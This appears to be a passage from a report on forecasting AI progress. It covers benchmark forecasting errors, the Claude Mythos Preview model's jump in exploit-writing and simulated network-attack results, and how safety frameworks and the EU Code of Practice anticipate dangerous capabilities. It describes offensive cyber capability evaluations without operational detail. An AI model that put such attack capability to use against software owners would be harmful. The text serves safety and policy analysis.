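The S-shaped curve would have been nearly right if the forecaster included o3's jump, but the straight line would not. Both would have been about 40 points too low if the forecaster started after the jump. Choosing the right shape therefore helps only if the forecaster also chooses the right starting point, and in late 2025 a sensible person could have dismissed o3's result as a one-off.

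Knowing about the S-shape of benchmark progress can also lead people to overshoot. Some AI Digest participants reasoned that scores on SWE-bench Verified had reached the steep part of the curve and would soon approach the maximum. Their median forecast was 7 points too high.

New training methods are harder to account for. Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast mathematics scores nearly two years before OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. A trend fitted to earlier models describes what earlier training objectives produced. To predict an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, a forecaster had to expect developers to find a better objective for mathematics, without knowing what it would be. Forecasters can use the past rate of such improvements to estimate how much faster models will improve in general, but not how much they will gain in a particular subject.

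The choice of questions also affects how accurate forecasters appear. People who build a benchmark look for tasks that current models fail, so scores start low and have far more room to rise than to fall. The mathematicians who built FrontierMath called its problems "our best guesses for challenges that would stump AI". Forecasters may then take the difficulty as evidence that progress will be slow. Some participants in the AI Digest survey did this with Cybench, basing their forecasts on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend in the scores. Developers also have a reason to work on whatever test people are watching. Forecasts in the survey were too low on Cybench and OSWorld, which started at 35% and 24.5%, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, which started at 72%. This pattern fits the explanation, though with so few benchmarks it could be chance.

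Some forecasting errors came from misjudging what companies would publish or from using an outdated score. Many participants thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on Cybench because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The organisers updated the survey's reference score for SWE-bench Verified several weeks late, and some participants reasoned from 55% when the best result was already 72%.

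### Who did better, and on what

A good general record did not guarantee good forecasts about AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the four AI results less than half the probability that experts did, although the two groups were equally accurate over all 38 questions. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, AI experts were in between, and company leaders came closest.

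That ranking may already be changing. In the LEAP survey of spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected models to complete 8-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2037. Superforecasters may have adjusted faster after being wrong, which is one of the habits that made them good forecasters.

Close attention to AI seems to have helped forecasters over a single year. In the AI Digest survey, Cotra came third, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of the project's staff came 10th and 16th out of 413. But it includes only staff who agreed to show their names, and those who did badly had less reason to agree. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

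Accuracy on near-term questions is also little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been on near-term questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

Broad trends were easier to forecast than particular abilities, though not always easy. The table compares three forecasts with events.

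| Forecast | Expected date | What happened | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon of about 3 hours (LEAP medians) | End of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | 8 months |
| 97% on FrontierMath (Todd) | 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | More than 3 years |
| Solution of a major open mathematics problem (AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 | About 28 years |

A time horizon summarises performance on many tasks, FrontierMath covers one subject, and a Millennium problem is a single achievement with no earlier scores to extrapolate. Comparing these forecasts exaggerates how much accuracy falls as the target narrows, because the forecasts with larger errors also looked further ahead. Forecasts of broad measures can also be badly wrong over short periods. The AI Digest participants expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025,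 but it reached $30.4 billion. The error arose partly because the survey had given them an outdated starting figure.

These predictions, like forecasts based on release dates, can help a developer decide when to have safeguards ready, but not which training objective to choose.

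## An untargeted capability: the hacking skill of Claude Mythos

Forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking in 2025, and a bigger jump came the following spring. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it decided not to release publicly, largely because of the model's skill at attacking software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to organisations that maintain important software so that they could look for flaws and fix them first.

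Hacking of this kind requires finding a flaw in a program and then exploiting it, which means building something that uses the flaw to crash the program or take control of the computer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests of both skills. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Another test grades the damage a model can do to open-source programs on a scale from 1 to 5. In about 7,000 runs, Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten programs.

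Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Claude Mythos to have its hacking abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. By their account, training produced a dangerous capability that it did not target.

### General improvement or direct training

A rival explanation is that Anthropic did use reinforcement learning on security tasks. The evidence for this is circumstantial. Hacking suits reinforcement learning because a program can check automatically whether an attack worked, and there is plenty of free software to practise on. Anthropic already had the tools for training models to write code, and it had experience building security exercises for its safety tests. The pattern of scores also fits, since Mythos Preview improved most in security, a good deal in coding and less in most other subjects. A spike in one subject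 often comes from training aimed at it.

However, this explanation contradicts a direct statement by Anthropic, the only organisation that knows what the model was trained on. General ability also rose unusually fast, as one would expect if hacking had improved along with everything else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) combines the results of hundreds of benchmarks into one index, which grew 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the recent period as in the earlier one, depending on where the analysts divided the two. The range is wide because the trend is based on few models.

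Software engineering results, however, weakly suggest that hacking skill did not simply follow coding skill. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calculates that METR's time horizons for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, and that including Mythos Preview shortens this only to 4.0 months. On AISI's security tasks, the model was far above the trend. If hacking had simply followed coding, one might expect a bigger departure from the coding trend too. The evidence is weak because adding one model to a fitted trend rarely changes the doubling time by much.

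Both explanations could be partly right. Suppose Anthropic rewarded the model for repairing faulty programs, and some of the faults were security flaws. The company could truthfully say that it had not explicitly trained the model to attack software, even though the model had practised many of the skills an attacker needs. Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

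Anthropic's training records would settle most of this. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate report on the model, has sections on evaluating training environments (the tasks a model practises on in reinforcement learning) and on monitoring training data. An auditor with access to those environments could count the security tasks among them. The auditor could also test versions of the model saved during training. A steady rise in exploit scores alongside coding scores throughout training would support Anthropic's account, while a jump soon after security tasks were introduced would support the rival one.

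The most convincing experiment would be to train two copies of the same pretrained model, one of them without any security tasks, and compare their hacking skill. Training an open model on security tasks would be cheaper but less informative. If it became a good hacker, that would show that direct training works, but not that Anthropic used it.

Hacking was an untargeted capability only if Anthropic didn't train Claude Mythos for it. If Anthropic did, its staff had good reason to expect the skill, and only people who didn't know the training plan would have been surprised. If it didn't, a forecaster would have had to work out how much improvements in coding and reasoning would carry over to hacking, and that kind of transfer is hard to predict before training.

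### How far the model was ahead of the trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index and compares each model with a straight line fitted to progress since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. At the earlier pace, models would have reached that level around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

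These figures mostly measure skill at exploiting flaws, because most of the benchmarks test that. This skill also worried Anthropic most, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for it hard enough to separate the best models, so it counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations. The total was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and the extra searching would have turned up more flaws even without a better model. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's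 advantage probably lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

AISI tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step exercise that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The exercise had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended network.

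| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 |

The previous model already got halfway through the attack on average, so counting only complete attacks would have made the ability seem to appear from nothing. Capability can also differ greatly between versions of the same model. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second exercise that the first version had failed to complete. Epoch AI found that an early version was close to GPT-5.5 and the April version was much stronger, so a forecast for "Mythos Preview" could have been right for one version and wrong for the other.

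AISI's longer record shows that the trend was already uncertain. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either estimate predicted.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's tasks. If that doubled every 8 months, it would reach roughly 28 minutes by April 2026; if it doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach about 41. AISI fits its curve to several models, so its own line would give somewhat different figures. But Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks that take experts eight hours or more, every time. With so few long tasks, and none over 12 hours, AISI can't measure how far above the trend the model is, or tell whether a new and faster trend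 has begun.

### Predictions made beforehand

People had recorded forecasts about AI and hacking before April 2026, including those in AI Digest's survey about Cybench scores and OpenAI's cybersecurity rating. Those forecasts were right about the direction of change, but predicting a competition score or a company's rating of its own models is different from predicting when a model would write working exploits for a major browser.

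AISI's February estimate is closer to the target and predates the announcement, but AISI made it internally and says that its curve is not a prediction. Epoch AI drew its trend line in June, after the event. Nobody could have drawn quite the same line in March, because it relies partly on newer, harder benchmarks. The best models were close to the maximum score on many of the older ones.

Anthropic had written in March that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This described an existing model and shouldn't count as a failed forecast, because staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24. The *System Card* says that early signs during training pointed to very strong general abilities, so the company held a 24-hour safety review before wide internal use. It says the jump in hacking skill showed up in testing.

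A forecaster with only the Firefox results would have had little to extrapolate from. Two successes show that an ability exists, but a success rate estimated from them has a typical relative error of about 70%. A count of partial successes, like the steps in AISI's exercise, would have been more useful.

Inside knowledge might also have helped with prediction. Anthropic attributes the acceleration in its general index to particular advances by its human researchers but keeps the details secret, so outsiders who extended public trends couldn't account for those advances. Someone inside the company could have tested them on small models first, although those tests would have predicted general ability better than hacking.

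### Naming dangers in advance

Anthropic says it did not target the skill in training, but cyber offence was already a recognised risk. Anthropic's compliance framework, published in December 2025 to meet a new Californian law, covered it and set out tiers of ability. The European Union's Code of Practice had named it too. Evaluators therefore had tests ready, and they identified the danger before any public release. An ability that nobody had thought of would be a much harder case.

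A safety policy can fail to cover a danger that has already been identified. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The *System Card* assesses Mythos Preview under that policy for sabotage, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and concludes that catastrophic risks remain low. It treats hacking in a separate chapter and says that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from" the policy's requirements. Anthropic withheld the model on its own judgement, so another company with the same written policy could have released it.

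Most commitments in such policies concern models that already exist, at least in part. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments to test models before deployment, during training and afterwards, and to halt development if a worrying ability appears before safeguards are ready. If a model is "significantly more capable", Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a discussion of how the model's abilities change the existing risk analysis. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has detailed provisions for these risk reports and for outside reviews of them. Such commitments can work without a forecast, as long as the developer tests for the right abilities and can stop in time.

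Anthropic now looks for acceleration by tracking its index of general ability, but calls this kind of evidence "highly noisy and backward-looking". A single index also can't show which skill will improve sharply.

Newer proposals still rely on lists of risks. In June 2026, two months after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended compulsory testing for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including cyberattacks. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, from companies with large AI revenues or research budgets. A regulator can enforce a list more easily than a general duty to look for danger, because it can specify a test for each item. But a company could pass every test with a model whose most dangerous skill isn't on the list.

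### Advance estimates in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code requires more foresight. Companies can choose to follow it to comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) contrasts this fixed list with a second procedure, in which companies draw up their own list of further risks.

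For each of the four risks, a company has to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its models haven't reached. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that fixing the tiers beforehand prevents a company from relaxing its standards just before a release. The company must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and joint forecasts with other companies, but it has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. METR's (2025) template for writing such a framework includes a section for these timelines.

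Several other provisions look ahead:

- When a company reviews its framework, it has to consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months.
- Its report on each model must describe the techniques it plans to use in the next six months, and how future models may differ in abilities and behaviour.
- Its tests must include open-ended ones, meant to reveal unexpected behaviour and emergent properties.
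- Its judgement of whether a risk is acceptable must include a safety margin, which allows for later improvements in ability and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

Open-ended testing is the provision most likely to reveal an unlisted ability, but it can happen only after a model exists. The timelines come earlier, but they cover listed risks and concern the company's models in general. The Code doesn't call for a forecast of what a particular training run will produce, or of how changing the training objective would alter the result.

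Mythos gives an idea of how large the safety margin might need to be. A company that had used Epoch AI's trend line to schedule its safeguards would have had them ready about 7 months late, and possibly as many as 13. One case isn't enough to set a standard margin, and a company that always prepared a year early would sometimes spend money on safeguards it didn't yet need.

The Code also lets the EU's AI Office check these estimates. Companies must give the office their full frameworks within five business days of confirming them, so it will have dated forecasts to compare with later events. However, the provisions on timelines do not set a required level of accuracy, and a company could offer a range so wide that it is almost never wrong. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter also warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier, and recommended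 a technical foresight unit to do it.
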